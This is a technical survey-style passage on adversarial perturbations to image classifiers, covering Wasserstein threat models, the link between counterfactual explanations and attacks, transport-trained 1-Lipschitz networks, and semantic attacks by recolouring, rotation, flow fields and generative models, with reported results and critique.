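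$$(0, \; 0, \; -t, \; +t, \; 0, \; 0)$$

which is an outline of the edge. It is also just a slight blur, and it would be the same for any classifier. An edge map of this kind reflects the content of the photograph without containing any information about what the classifier has learned.

Even without the entropy term, the constraints keep some of the perturbation near the object in certain images. A black pixel has no intensity to lose, and with 5-by-5 windows it can gain intensity only from pixels within two rows and two columns of it. Most of the background in MNIST images therefore cannot change, whatever the classifier is sensitive to. An ℓ∞ attacker does not have this restriction. The lack of background noise around a digit is thus partly due to the threat model, and is weak evidence about whether the classifier relies on the digit's shape.

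### Shifts, rotations and blur

If the Wasserstein distance captures natural changes to images, training against it might be expected to help with them. Hu and colleagues tested this on classifiers that they had trained against their own stronger attack. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| Test images | Standard classifier | Wasserstein-trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 94.8% | 84.4% |
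| Shifted by 20% of the width | 93.6% | 81.7% |
| Rotated by 10° | 86.6% | 81.3% |
| Rotated by 20° | 64.1% | 70.6% |
| Blurred, 3 pixels wide | 35.1% | 69.5% |
| Blurred, 7 pixels wide | 15.4% | 24.7% |

Training helped greatly with a mild blur and slightly with the largest rotation, but it did not help with shifts. On MNIST, it made the classifier worse at recognizing blurred digits. Hu and colleagues conclude that training rarely protects against such changes and clearly succeeded only on blurred CIFAR-10 images.

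Distance explains part of this. A shift of 20% had an average Wasserstein distance of 3.7 on CIFAR-10, far beyond the radii at which any of these classifiers resists a strong attack. A 5-by-5 window also prevents the training attack from imitating a shift of more than two pixels. But distance can't explain why blur is different. The mild blur was 0.8 away and the 10° rotation 1.6, and a 5° rotation, also at 0.8, showed no benefit. The kind of movement seems to matter. Training against moves between neighbouring pixels may make a classifier rely less on fine detail, which is what a blur removes.

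Shifts and rotations also move all the intensity in one part of the image in nearly the same direction. The threat model does not require this, so an attacker may move intensity left from one pixel and right from the next. Hu and colleagues suggest adding a smoothness constraint, such as a limit on how much the movements vary across the image. They left this to future work because the constraint is not convex and would not fit into the existing projection. The constraint would make the threat model somewhat less general, but the perturbations would look more like real distortions.

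### Are these perturbations more meaningful?

A perturbation can trace the edges of a photograph without changing what the photograph shows. An outline of a dog in the perturbation reflects the original image, and isn't evidence that the perturbed photograph looks more like a cat or that the perturbation contains patterns that predict "cat". In the masking effect that Menn and colleagues found, the perturbation also showed the original object, but that shape emerged from averaging attacks on many networks, whereas a blur can produce an outline without any network.

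The evidence that Wasserstein perturbations are more meaningful consists mostly of example images. Wong and colleagues compare one MNIST perturbation with its ℓ∞ counterpart and show ten from CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues, who take the opposing view, also rely on examples, but their evidence is stronger because they vary the entropy term and show that the shapes appear and disappear with it. *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers* (2021) reports fewer grey artefacts around digits when its attack minimises Wasserstein distance instead of ℓ2 distance, but this doesn't show that the perturbations depict anything.

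appliedAI found that LPIPS, a perceptual distance, is unsuitable for comparing threat models. To test it, appliedAI made perturbations against one network and added each one to the image it was made for and to other images, where it looked much the same but usually did not fool classifiers. LPIPS should give similar distances in both cases. For Wasserstein attacks it did not, even when it used a different network from the one under attack, so the perturbations had in effect fooled LPIPS too. For ℓ∞ attacks, the distances were much closer once LPIPS used a different network, so it would treat the two kinds of attack unequally. appliedAI concludes that human surveys are still necessary.

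Such a survey would have to match attacks by how often they fool the classifier, since a Wasserstein radius of 0.005 and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 are in different units. It would also need accurate attacks, or people would partly be judging the effects of the entropy term. The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues could address the other half of the question without viewers. If a new classifier learned the real classes from images with sparse Wasserstein perturbations, labelled with the attacker's targets, then those perturbations would carry information about the classes that people can't see.

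## When is an adversarial perturbation also an explanation of the decision?

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that shows what would have had to differ for the classifier to decide otherwise. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that she would have received the loan with €5,000 more salary a year and one fewer outstanding loan. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, sets this beside an attack on the same system, in which the applicant gets the loan by claiming two more pets than she has. The same search can produce both. It looks for the input *x*′ that minimises

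$$d(x, x') + \lambda \, d'(f(x'), y_{\text{des}})$$

where the first term is the distance from the original and the second is how far the classifier's output is from the desired one. This is essentially the smallest-change search of Szegedy and colleagues.

### What separates an explanation from an attack

As Freiesleben recounts, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell brought counterfactual explanations into machine learning in 2017 and called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". They thought the main differences were that attacks use other distance measures and often produce inputs that could not occur in reality. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, agree that the two are formally equivalent but say they differ in what the inputs mean. Because a single pixel value, unlike a salary, means nothing to a person, they conclude that explaining a deep network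 requires interpreting its hidden layers. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent and derived upper bounds on the distance between their solutions.

Freiesleben rejects the equivalence of counterfactuals and adversarial examples by imagining a classifier that is always right. The closest image to a given 3 that this classifier labels 9 would be a real 9, so the classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. He concludes that an adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be.

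He adds that a counterfactual also differs in a smaller way, because it must be the *closest* input that gets a different decision, whereas an attacker only needs one that is close enough. Suppose a higher salary alone would have got a rejected applicant the loan, but the bank shows the applicant an example with a higher salary and a different gender. Gender then looks like a cause of the rejection even if it played no part.

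These definitions overlap a great deal. A cat image with the smallest perturbation that makes a standard classifier call it a truck is misclassified, and it is also the closest input with a different decision. It supports a true statement about the classifier, but that statement tells a person almost nothing. Freiesleben deals with this by counting a counterfactual as an *explanation* only when someone presents it in a way that people can understand, which brings back much of what Browne and Swift said about meaning.

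Closeness can also conflict with plausibility. The closest input with a different decision lies at the boundary between two classes, where a good classifier is uncertain and a person may be too. Methods for images therefore usually go well past the boundary, until the classifier is confident. The resulting image is clearer, but it may include changes that weren't needed to change the decision.

### Training a classifier with optimal transport

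The strongest theoretical case for treating attacks as explanations concerns 1-Lipschitz classifiers, whose score never changes by more than the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Robustness in Classification Using Optimal Transport with Hinge Regularization*, proposed a loss for training them. For two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, the hinge-Kantorovich–Rubinstein loss is

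$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \nu}\left[ f(x) \right] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\left[ f(x) \right] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[ \max(0, \, m - y f(x)) \right]$$

where μ is the distribution of images in class +1, ν is the distribution in class −1, and the sign of *f* gives the decision.

The first two terms reward a low average score on class −1 and a high one on class +1. Because the scores of two images can differ by at most the distance between them, the largest possible gap between the averages equals the Wasserstein distance between the classes, a result called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. Here, the Wasserstein distance treats each image as a point and moves it to a partner in the other class. The third term, the hinge, penalises every image whose score is not on the correct side of zero by at least the margin *m*. The weight λ sets how much the hinge counts.

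The transport terms alone make a poor classifier, because they reward a gap between the classes' average scores rather than a clean separation. For example, if class −1 is at 1 on a line and class +1 is split evenly between 0 and 10, the best score under these terms is the distance from 1. The points at 0 and 10 then score 1 and 9. The average scores are 0 for class −1 and 5 for class +1, so a threshold halfway between them, at 2.5, misclassifies the point at 0. Serrurier and colleagues saw the same kind of failure on two interlocking crescents of points that are easy to separate. A hinge term alone has the opposite weakness, because it ignores every image already outside the margin.

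Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, proved two results about the function *f* that minimises this loss. If *z* is the partner of *x* in the other class under the optimal transport plan, then

$$z = x - t \, \nabla f(x)$$

for some number *t*, so the gradient lies along the line from the image to its partner. Moreover, the point

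$$x_b = x - f(x) \, \nabla f(x)$$

lies exactly on the decision boundary, and no point on the boundary is closer to *x*.

At the optimum, the scores of an image and its partner differ by exactly the distance between them. A 1-Lipschitz score cannot change faster than that, so it must change at the full rate along the whole straight line between the two. The gradient therefore has length 1 and lies along that line. If we move from an image *x* in class +1 toward its partner, the score reaches zero after a distance of *f*(*x*). No shorter path can reach zero, because the score would have to change faster than the 1-Lipschitz bound allows.

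If one class lies at +1 on a line, the other at −1, and the margin is 1, the minimiser is *f*(*x*) = *x*. The first two terms give −1 − 1 = −2, the lowest value possible, and the hinge is zero. Shifting the function to *x* + *c* would leave the first two terms unchanged but put one class inside the margin, which would raise the hinge. From +1, the attack moves to 1 − 1 × 1 = 0, the boundary. The transport continues in the same direction to −1, a total distance of 2. The attack and the explanation differ only in distance, and only the explanation ends at a point where data exist.

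The proofs assume an exact minimum over all 1-Lipschitz functions, known distributions, and two classes that do not overlap, with a margin small enough for the gap between them. Constraints on every layer of the trained networks limit how fast the score can change, but the networks only approximate the minimum. For several classes, the networks use one score per class, trained against all the others. The published pictures also go much further than the boundary. The step *f*(*x*)∇*f*(*x*) should reach the boundary, but Serrurier and colleagues multiply it by 10 to open or close a mouth and by 5 to 20 to add a moustache. In theory, the partner can be that far away, but a trained network's gradient at the original image may not point to it accurately.

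The theorem does not guarantee a picture that people can read, even at the exact optimum. In the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues with 10,000 weak features, the class averages differ by 1.8 in the strong feature and by 0.06 in each weak one. Together, the weak features contribute 36 of the 39 units of squared distance between the averages, so transport from one class to the other would mostly change the weak features, and the perturbation would look like noise. People can read the pictures when the largest differences between two classes, measured in ℓ2, are also visible.

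### How the transport-trained networks perform

Serrurier and colleagues measured each pixel's importance by the size of the gradient there. One of their tests, μFidelity, replaces random sets of pixels with noise or a blank value and correlates the drop in the score with the measured importance of those pixels. On ImageNet, with noise as the replacement, the correlation was 0.240 for the transport-trained network and 0.004 for a standard one. For distinguishing cats from dogs, the figures were 0.091 and 0.080. The large gains are partly expected from the theory, since a score that changes at a steady rate is easier to predict from its gradient.

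Other tests, including insertion, were less favourable. Insertion starts from a blank image, restores the most important pixels first, and measures how quickly the classifier's score recovers. On face images, the gradient map came last of six methods in this test for both the transport-trained and the standard network.

They also compared the gradient maps with maps of the image regions that people find important for recognising ImageNet objects. The score is the rank correlation between the two, divided by the typical agreement between people:

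| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 0.33 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 74.8% | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50 trained to match people's maps | 77.0% | 0.44 |
| Transport-trained ResNet-50 | 67.0% | 0.54 |
| Transport-trained, twice the parameters | 70.0% | 0.57 |

The score of 0.57 was the highest among more than 100 networks, and the method beat even a network trained for this purpose. The adversarially trained network is a weak comparison, however, because it was probably only slightly robust. It lost only about one point of accuracy, whereas ImageNet networks trained at the usual radii lose 14 to 18. Serrurier and colleagues infer that their networks rely less on spurious correlations, but the maps show only *where* a network is sensitive. A network could be sensitive to the right part of an animal and still respond to the wrong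 feature there.

The transport-trained networks are six to nine points less accurate on ImageNet and two points less accurate on cats and dogs (96% against 98%), and they take three to six times as long to train. The face results are harder to call comparable. The standard network detected 47% of the moustaches and falsely detected one on 1% of the other faces. The transport-trained network detected 86% but falsely detected one on 24% of the other faces. Only 4% of the faces have a moustache, so about seven in eight of its detections were wrong. A different threshold would change this balance, but the paper's explanation scores on faces are for this same attribute.

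The counterfactuals are clearest for clothing, faces, and cats and dogs. When a picture was turned into a cat, the gradient mainly changed the colour of the eyes and the size of the nose, and the result was not a perfect cat. Serrurier and colleagues take this to mean that the classifier needs those details rather than a full concept of a cat. They found no convincing counterfactuals on ImageNet, perhaps because transport among 1,000 classes is hard to learn.

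### Comparing images with prototypes

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) combines a limit on sensitivity with another kind of explanation. The classifier stores one prototype image per class. A network converts each image into a short list of numbers, its embedding, and the classifier chooses the class whose prototype has the nearest embedding. If moving an image's embedding by less than ε cannot change the decision, and the network stretches distances by at most a factor *L*, then changing the image itself by less than ε/*L* cannot change the decision either.

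Khan and colleagues add random noise to the training images and penalise the network whenever the embedding moves too far, instead of building the limit into each layer. On MNIST, the classifier kept about 53% accuracy under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, while all the networks without the penalty were near zero. But the penalty does not enforce the limit, so the robustness is measured and not certified. The network exceeded the target of *L* = 0.032 on 25% of the sampled pairs for MNIST and 95% for CIFAR-10.

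Khan and colleagues argue that an interpretable classifier should change its prediction only when the image has changed enough to alter a person's judgement. In their assessment, the MNIST classifier roughly meets this standard, but on colour images the prediction changes while a person would still see the original class. They did not test this assessment with viewers.

The prototypes need similar caution. Each starts as a training photograph, and training then adjusts its pixels to improve the classifier's decisions. If the embedding is sensitive to faint patterns, these adjustments could change a prototype's embedding substantially while the prototype still looks like an ordinary truck. "This image resembles that truck" would then be a poor explanation of the decision. A limit on sensitivity that held in practice would reduce this risk, which is another reason the violations on CIFAR-10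 matter.

### Sparse changes to robust classifiers

An explanation can also come from an ordinary attack on a robust classifier, given a suitable norm. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, look for the allowed image with the highest probability of the target class *k*:

$$\max_{x \in [0,1]^d, \; \|x - x_0\|_{1.5} \le \varepsilon} \; \log p(k \mid x)$$

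The ℓ1.5 norm was chosen because earlier counterfactuals made with ℓ2 altered the background as well as the object, while ℓ1 gave a few pixels unnatural, extreme colours. As the power law predicts, ℓ1.5 concentrates the perturbation on the sensitive regions without shrinking it to dots.

No efficient projection onto an ℓ1.5 ball is available for PGD, so Boreiko and colleagues use the Frank–Wolfe method, as Wu and colleagues did for transport plans. Each step moves part of the way towards the allowed image that maximises a linear approximation of the log-probability. Because the allowed set is convex, the result stays inside it and needs no projection. The steps get smaller over time, and shrink further when progress stalls.

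The changes were compared with outlines of the objects, which, unlike activation maps, do not depend on the network. The overlap between the changed pixels and the object (the area they share divided by the area they cover together) averaged 0.38 for ℓ1.5, 0.35 for ℓ2 and 0.05 for ℓ1. The ℓ1 figure is low mostly because ℓ1 perturbations change so few pixels.

They also asked 18 machine-learning researchers to judge counterfactuals for 94 images. The table gives the share of judgements in which a picture had each property:

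| Property | ℓ1 | ℓ1.5 | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| Shows meaningful features of the target class | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Changes are subtle but understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

The ℓ1.5 pictures were therefore subtler than the ℓ2 pictures and slightly more realistic, but no more meaningful. In more than a third of the judgements, participants found no meaningful features of the target class. They judged only how the pictures looked. A stricter test of an explanation would measure whether it helps people predict how the classifier will label new images.

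An adversarial perturbation's value as an explanation depends on the classifier being robust, as *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) had already shown for ℓ2. But high robust accuracy is not enough. In tests by Boreiko and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with random noise kept 71% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, yet its counterfactuals showed little of the target class. The most robust classifier in the comparison also produced less realistic images than two slightly less robust ones.

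### Borrowing an image generator

Most classifiers in use are not robust, so researchers have turned to diffusion models to explain them. One method makes a counterfactual by partly noising the original photograph and then using a diffusion model to remove the noise in steps. At each step, the classifier's gradient is used to shift the image towards the target class. The diffusion model keeps the result realistic, and a penalty keeps it close to the original.

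*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) made this work for any ImageNet classifier, but it needed a second, adversarially robust classifier to prevent trivial changes with no visible meaning. The final image therefore depends on the robust classifier and the diffusion model as well as the classifier under study. Freiesleben's warning about stand-in models applies because an explanation has to be faithful to the model it explains, whereas an attacker can use any model that produces a working attack.

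In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) try to do without the robust classifier. They use heat-map methods to choose the region to change, keep only part of the attack's gradient, and use a diffusion model to draw the change. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) also confines the changes to a region chosen beforehand, so that a viewer can attribute the new decision to that region. However, the generator may still change several things within the region at once.

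Progress is hard to judge because the methods lack a common test. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) criticizes evaluations for varying widely and often relying mainly on individual examples or small user studies.

### Does the picture show the classifier's reasons?

Suppose a classifier recognises zebras by their stripes alone. Its gradient pushes a picture of a horse towards stripes, and the diffusion model, which has learned what zebras look like, also adds an upright mane. The picture is convincing and the classifier classifies it as a zebra, but a viewer might wrongly conclude that the mane affected the decision. If the classifier relies on an unrealistic feature, a good generator tends to remove it, so the picture may not show what the decision depended on.

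Boreiko and colleagues avoid generators for this reason, and their best examples show flaws that a generator might have hidden. When they altered a picture of a coral reef to make the classifier label it "tiger shark", a shark appeared. When they chose "white shark" as the target, a pattern of bars appeared, with no shark. Many of the white shark photographs in the training set show parts of the cage that protects the diver.

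Images perturbed toward the class "granny smith", a kind of apple, kept acquiring marks that looked like text. Of about 1,300 training images for that class, 90 had a watermark, 53 of them from the same photo agency. When Boreiko and colleagues added that agency's watermark to the test images, the share of "granny smith" answers that were correct fell from 61% to 44% for the robust classifier and from 90% to 53% for a standard ResNet-50. If the test set had 30 granny smith pictures, which would fit these percentages, the ResNet-50 misclassified 22 other objects as granny smiths, up from 3. The watermark therefore affects the answer but rarely decides it by itself.

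This test is much stronger evidence than the pictures because it changes the suspected cause directly, in new images, without using the classifier's gradient. The counterfactuals were made with the robust classifier, but the watermark also misled standard classifiers, presumably because they were trained on similar images. A counterfactual made with one classifier can therefore suggest what to check in another, but it does not show that the other has the same weakness.

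For transport-trained networks, the theory links the features the classifier uses more closely to the differences between classes in the data, since at the optimum the classifier's gradient follows the transport between the classes. If men have most of the moustaches in a collection of faces, a perturbation that adds a moustache may also make the face look more masculine, and the optimal classifier would use both changes. A trained network may weight them differently. Changing only the moustache and then only the other features would show how much each contributes to its decision.

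## What if the attacker may change only colour, shape or content?

Several threat models limit the attacker to one kind of change, such as recolouring the image or bending an outline, instead of setting a distance budget. The perturbation is then easy to describe because the attacker could make no other kind. An attacker who may only rotate a photograph will produce a rotated photograph, even if the classifier's weights are random numbers. We therefore learn little about the classifier from being able to describe the perturbation. We can learn more from which of the permitted changes succeed. A classifier that fails on many rotations but few shifts has a specific weakness, which its training data may explain.

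### Two or three numbers per image

In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) let the attacker choose only two numbers, one added to the hue of every pixel and the other to its saturation. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, and saturation is how colourful the pixel is. The attack doesn't change the pixel's value, which is the highest of its red, green and blue levels. It tries up to 1,000 random pairs of numbers, starting with pure hue shifts and gradually allowing larger changes in saturation. On CIFAR-10, this cut the accuracy of a VGG-16 network from 93.6% to 5.7%.

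The 5.7% is the network's accuracy when the attacker can try up to 1,000 recolourings of each image. The first attempt, a random hue shift, fooled the network on only about 14% of images. The network therefore usually recognises a recoloured image, but for nearly every image at least one recolouring fools it. Training on randomly recoloured images raised accuracy under attack to 69.1%, which means that much of the weakness came from the colours in the original training images.

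A hue shift can also change brightness. Pure yellow and pure blue have the same "value", but the usual formula for converting to greyscale gives yellow a brightness of 0.89 and blue 0.11. Shifting the hue can therefore turn a light object dark, and the network may be reacting to the change in brightness. *ColorFool* (2019) notes that even small hue shifts can produce unnatural colours. Its method instead changes colours region by region, sparing the regions where people would notice most.

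With three numbers, an attacker can rotate and shift the image. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, move the pixel at position (*u*, *v*), measured from the centre, to

$$(u \cos\theta - v \sin\theta + \delta_u, \;\; u \sin\theta + v \cos\theta + \delta_v)$$

with angles of up to 30° and, on CIFAR-10, shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction. They tried all 775 combinations on a grid. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 2.8%, although the classifier still got 60.9% right after a single random combination.

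Gradients help surprisingly little here. PGD on the three numbers left accuracy at 62.7%, whereas picking the worst of ten random combinations reduced it to 20.1%. The loss has many low peaks, and PGD gets stuck on them. By contrast, Mądry and colleagues found that PGD under an ℓ∞ budget reached almost the same loss from different starting points.

Rotations alone reduced accuracy to 24.7% and shifts alone to 66.2%, but the two ranges are not comparable, because a 30° rotation moves a corner pixel by about 11 pixels and the largest shift moves it by about 4. Changing the training gives better evidence about the classifier. Standard training on CIFAR-10 crops the images at random, which has much the same effect as shifting them. When Engstrom and colleagues left out the cropping, accuracy under shifts fell by 20 percentage points and accuracy under rotations by only 6. The classifier had evidently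 resisted shifts partly because it was trained on similar images.

A single angle that causes an error is much less informative. For many ImageNet photographs, the angles that fool the classifier form separate clusters, so it may fail at one angle and classify the photograph correctly at a larger one. Failing to recognise a dog tilted by 17°, for example, wouldn't mean that the classifier has trouble with tilted dogs in general.

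### One function for every colour

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, allow many more recolourings. An ordinary attack adds a separate change to each pixel, while theirs applies a single function *f* to all of them:

$$(x_1, \ldots, x_n) \to (f(x_1), \ldots, f(x_n))$$

where *x*ᵢ is the colour of pixel *i*. Two pixels with the same colour must still match afterwards, which preserves outlines and shading. A limit on the distance between *f*(*c*) and *c* keeps every colour close to its original. The attack also pays a penalty when similar colours change differently:

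$$\sum_{j} \sum_{k \in N(j)} \left\| (f(g_j) - g_j) - (f(g_k) - g_k) \right\|_2$$

Here the *g*ⱼ are points on a grid of colours, and *N*(*j*) is the set of neighbours of point *j* on that grid. The attack sets *f* at the grid points and interpolates between them. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-32 from 92.2% to 3.0%.

A single function still leaves the attacker a lot of freedom when the image has few repeated colours. The grid has 16 × 32 × 32 points with three numbers each, or 49,152 numbers in total, 16 times as many as in the image itself. Only the grid points near colours that occur in the image matter. When Laidlaw and Feizi used a finer grid for brightness, the attack could turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple, so they made the grid coarser. The tidy look of the recolouring therefore depends on the grid and the penalty, and is not evidence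 that the classifier treats colours in a tidy way.

They also trained a classifier that converts every image to greyscale first. It classified 88.3% of ordinary images correctly, but only 4.1% under the recolouring attack. This classifier receives no information about hue, so the attack must have caused its errors by changing brightness, not hue. It is unclear whether the same is true of the colour classifier. An attack that changed hue and saturation but kept greyscale brightness fixed would help to answer this.

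### Moving each pixel a little

The flow-field attack keeps the colours and moves them. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, give every pixel *p* of the new image a displacement (Δ*u*ₚ, Δ*v*ₚ), which says where in the original image to fetch its colour. If that place lies between pixels, the attack takes a weighted average of the nearest four. It then minimises

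$$L_{\text{adv}}(x, f) + \tau \sum_p \sum_{q \in N(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p - \Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p - \Delta v_q)^2}$$

where *f* is now the whole field of displacements. The first term is the gap between the highest other score and the target's score, and stops mattering once the target is on top. The second makes neighbouring pixels move together, and τ sets its weight. Against a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, 99.6% of the attacks succeeded. In a test with ImageNet-like photographs, people saw an original beside its altered version for two seconds and picked the altered one as more realistic 47% of the time, where 50% would mean that they could not tell.

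Xiao and colleagues noticed that the displacements were largest along the edges of objects, and took this as a sign that edges are important for misleading classifiers. But this pattern follows partly from the threat model. If every pixel in a row with values (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8) is given the value a tenth of a pixel to its right, the third pixel becomes 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26 and the others stay the same. For small displacements, the effect on the loss is proportional to the input gradient at a pixel multiplied by how steeply the image changes there. This effect is zero in flat areas, so the attack would favour edges whatever the classifier had learned.

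In a photograph of a mountain bike and other objects, nearly 90% of the displacement was on the bike, whether the target was goldfish, Maltese dog or tabby cat. The other objects presumably had edges too, so the threat model doesn't explain why the displacement was concentrated on the bike. But this is only one photograph, and the bike may have had the most edges.

"Change of shape" may also be the wrong description of flow-field attacks. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that they tend to shuffle pixels locally in a few regions rather than deform the whole object, however heavily the objective penalised uneven movement. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the typical displacement was far less than one pixel, which is hard to distinguish from a slight change of brightness along an edge.

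The table below compares the threat models so far on CIFAR-10. Laidlaw and Feizi ran the tests in the last two rows on the same network they used for their own attack.

| Allowed change | Numbers the attacker chooses | Ordinary images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift hue and saturation | 2 | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Rotate and shift | 3 | 92.6% | 2.8% |
| One function for all colours | up to 49,152 | 92.2% | 3.0% |
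| Flow field | 2,048 | 92.2% | 0.9% |
| Any change up to 8/255 | 3,072 | 92.2% | 0.0% |

The budgets are too different to rank the attacks by strength, but the second column helps explain the errors. An attacker who controls only two or three numbers cannot hide a faint pattern in the image, so the visible change or a direct side effect of it must have caused the error. Rotation has two such side effects, black corners and a slight blur. Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on images with a wide black border, so that nothing was cut off, and accuracy still fell to 6.6%. Blur is not the main cause either, because in the Wasserstein experiments described earlier, a standard classifier did much worse at 20° than at 10°, although interpolation blurs an image about equally at both angles.

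### Searching a generator

A generator offers much greater freedom. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dispense with the original photograph altogether. They train a generator *g* that turns a list of random numbers *z* and a class *y* into an image of that class. The attack then looks for a *z* that minimises

$$-\log f(t \mid g(z, y)) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max(|z_i - z_i^0| - \varepsilon, \, 0) - \lambda_2 \log c(y \mid g(z, y))$$

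The first term makes the classifier *f* output *t*. The second keeps *z* near a random starting point *z*⁰, because otherwise the search might keep finding the same image. The third keeps the output of *c*, a second classifier trained along with the generator, at the intended class *y*.

When an attack changes an image only slightly, the label can be assumed to stay the same. Song and colleagues generated images without an original, so they had five people label each one and took the majority. They attacked two MNIST classifiers that had certificates against perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel. For the stronger classifier, the certificate guaranteed that such perturbations could cause errors on at most 5.8% of digits. All the generated images fooled this classifier by construction, and the majority label matched the intended one for 88.8% of them. The certificate remains valid because it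 only covers images close to a given digit.

People confirmed only 57% of the images meant to be a 1, compared with 81% to 96% for the other digits. Perhaps few ways of drawing a 1 fool this classifier but not people. The generator may also draw poor 1s when the search pushes it away from typical ones. Having people label ordinary generated 1s would help to distinguish between these explanations.

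The generator also limits what the attack can find. According to *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019), adversarial training quickly stops the attack of Song and colleagues, because their generator is fixed and the classifier learns to handle the images that generator can make. A generator that keeps training against the classifier overcomes this defence. An error found through a fixed generator may therefore come from a gap between that generator's images and the classifier's training data, and training on those images won't necessarily remove the classifier's other errors.

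### Changing a layer inside a decoder

Čermák and Adam (2021), in *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers*, place the perturbation somewhere between a generator's input and its pixels. A decoder turns a code *z*₀ into an image *x*₀ through a series of layers. They cut it into a first part *D*₁ and a second part *D*₂, add a perturbation *p* at the cut, and solve

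$$\min_p \; d(x, x_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x = D_2(D_1(z_0) + p) \;\text{ and }\; x \text{ is misclassified}$$

where *d* is either the ℓ2 or the Wasserstein distance. If *D*₁ does nothing, the attack changes the code, much as Song and colleagues do. If *D*₂ does nothing, it is an ordinary attack on pixels.

The effect of a perturbation depends on which decoder layer it enters, because each layer works at a different scale. Suppose a decoder starts from a 4-by-4 grid and doubles its resolution five times, to 128 by 128. A change to one cell of the first grid affects a patch at least 32 pixels wide, and the remaining layers turn it into fur or sky. A change just before the last layer affects a few neighbouring pixels, and almost no processing remains to give it a recognisable form. In one example, perturbing the first layer made a bird entirely black against a uniform background,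 while perturbing the third produced something close to pixel noise.

On MNIST, Čermák and Adam compared their attack with a standard one that minimises ℓ2 distance in pixels. These are mean distances over 90 digits, for attacks that accept any error:

| Attack | ℓ2, standard classifier | Wasserstein, standard classifier | ℓ2, robust classifier | Wasserstein, robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
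| Pixels, minimising ℓ2 | 7.85 | 1.77 | 17.36 | 0.78 |
| Decoder, minimising ℓ2 | 15.28 | 1.49 | 22.78 | 2.48 |
| Decoder, minimising Wasserstein | 20.87 | 0.08 | 24.68 | 0.19 |

Requiring the attack to go through the decoder roughly doubled the ℓ2 distance needed to fool the standard classifier. Minimising Wasserstein distance made the Wasserstein distance far smaller but the ℓ2 distance larger. The ℓ2 figures are useful only for comparison because they are apparently on a different scale. One of the targeted attacks has a mean of 29.75, which is more than the distance of 28 between an all-black 28-by-28 image and an all-white one.

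The best-known examples in the paper are ImageNet animals that the classifier labels "broccoli" after the attack. The attack gave one bird a longer beak and another a thicker one, and changed the texture of a dog's fur. People can describe these changes, but a longer beak does not make a bird look more like broccoli. Either the classifier associates longer beaks with broccoli, or something else in the image changed the label.

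The way the attack works points to the second explanation. It starts from a picture of broccoli and makes it more like the photograph of the animal, while the classifier continues to label it "broccoli". The final image keeps some traces of the broccoli picture, such as a green tint. When Čermák and Adam perturbed the first layer and started from a different broccoli picture, whose code favoured white, the final image was whiter. The photograph, the classifier and the target were the same, so the visible difference came from the starting picture. Several describable changes would have worked, and the one that appears depends on the starting picture.

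### Constraints written in words

Recent attacks use diffusion models and let the user state the constraint as a sentence. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, look for an image that satisfies

$$x_{\text{adv}} \in \mathcal{S}(\text{Text}) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{M}(x_{\text{adv}}) \in A_{\text{Text}}$$

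where *S*(Text) is the set of images that match the text, *M* is the classifier, and *A*(Text) contains the answers that conflict with the text. At each of the later steps in which the diffusion model removes noise, the attack predicts roughly what the finished image will look like, using at most four large steps, and adjusts the current noisy version so that the classifier will get the finished one wrong.

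Text is a loose constraint, since "a dog in a park" fits countless images and has no sharp boundary. Hu, Wang and colleagues therefore also keep the finished image within a fixed ℓ2 distance of the one the diffusion model would have made without the attack. The text sets the subject, but an ordinary norm still limits the adversarial change. The same description fits both images, so it can't explain why the classifier got only the attacked one wrong.

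They also point out that when an attack follows the gradient back through the entire diffusion process, it is hard to tell whether it has fooled the classifier or the generator. If it has fooled the generator, the generated image no longer matches the text, and the classifier may be right to give another answer.

### Did the visible change fool the classifier?

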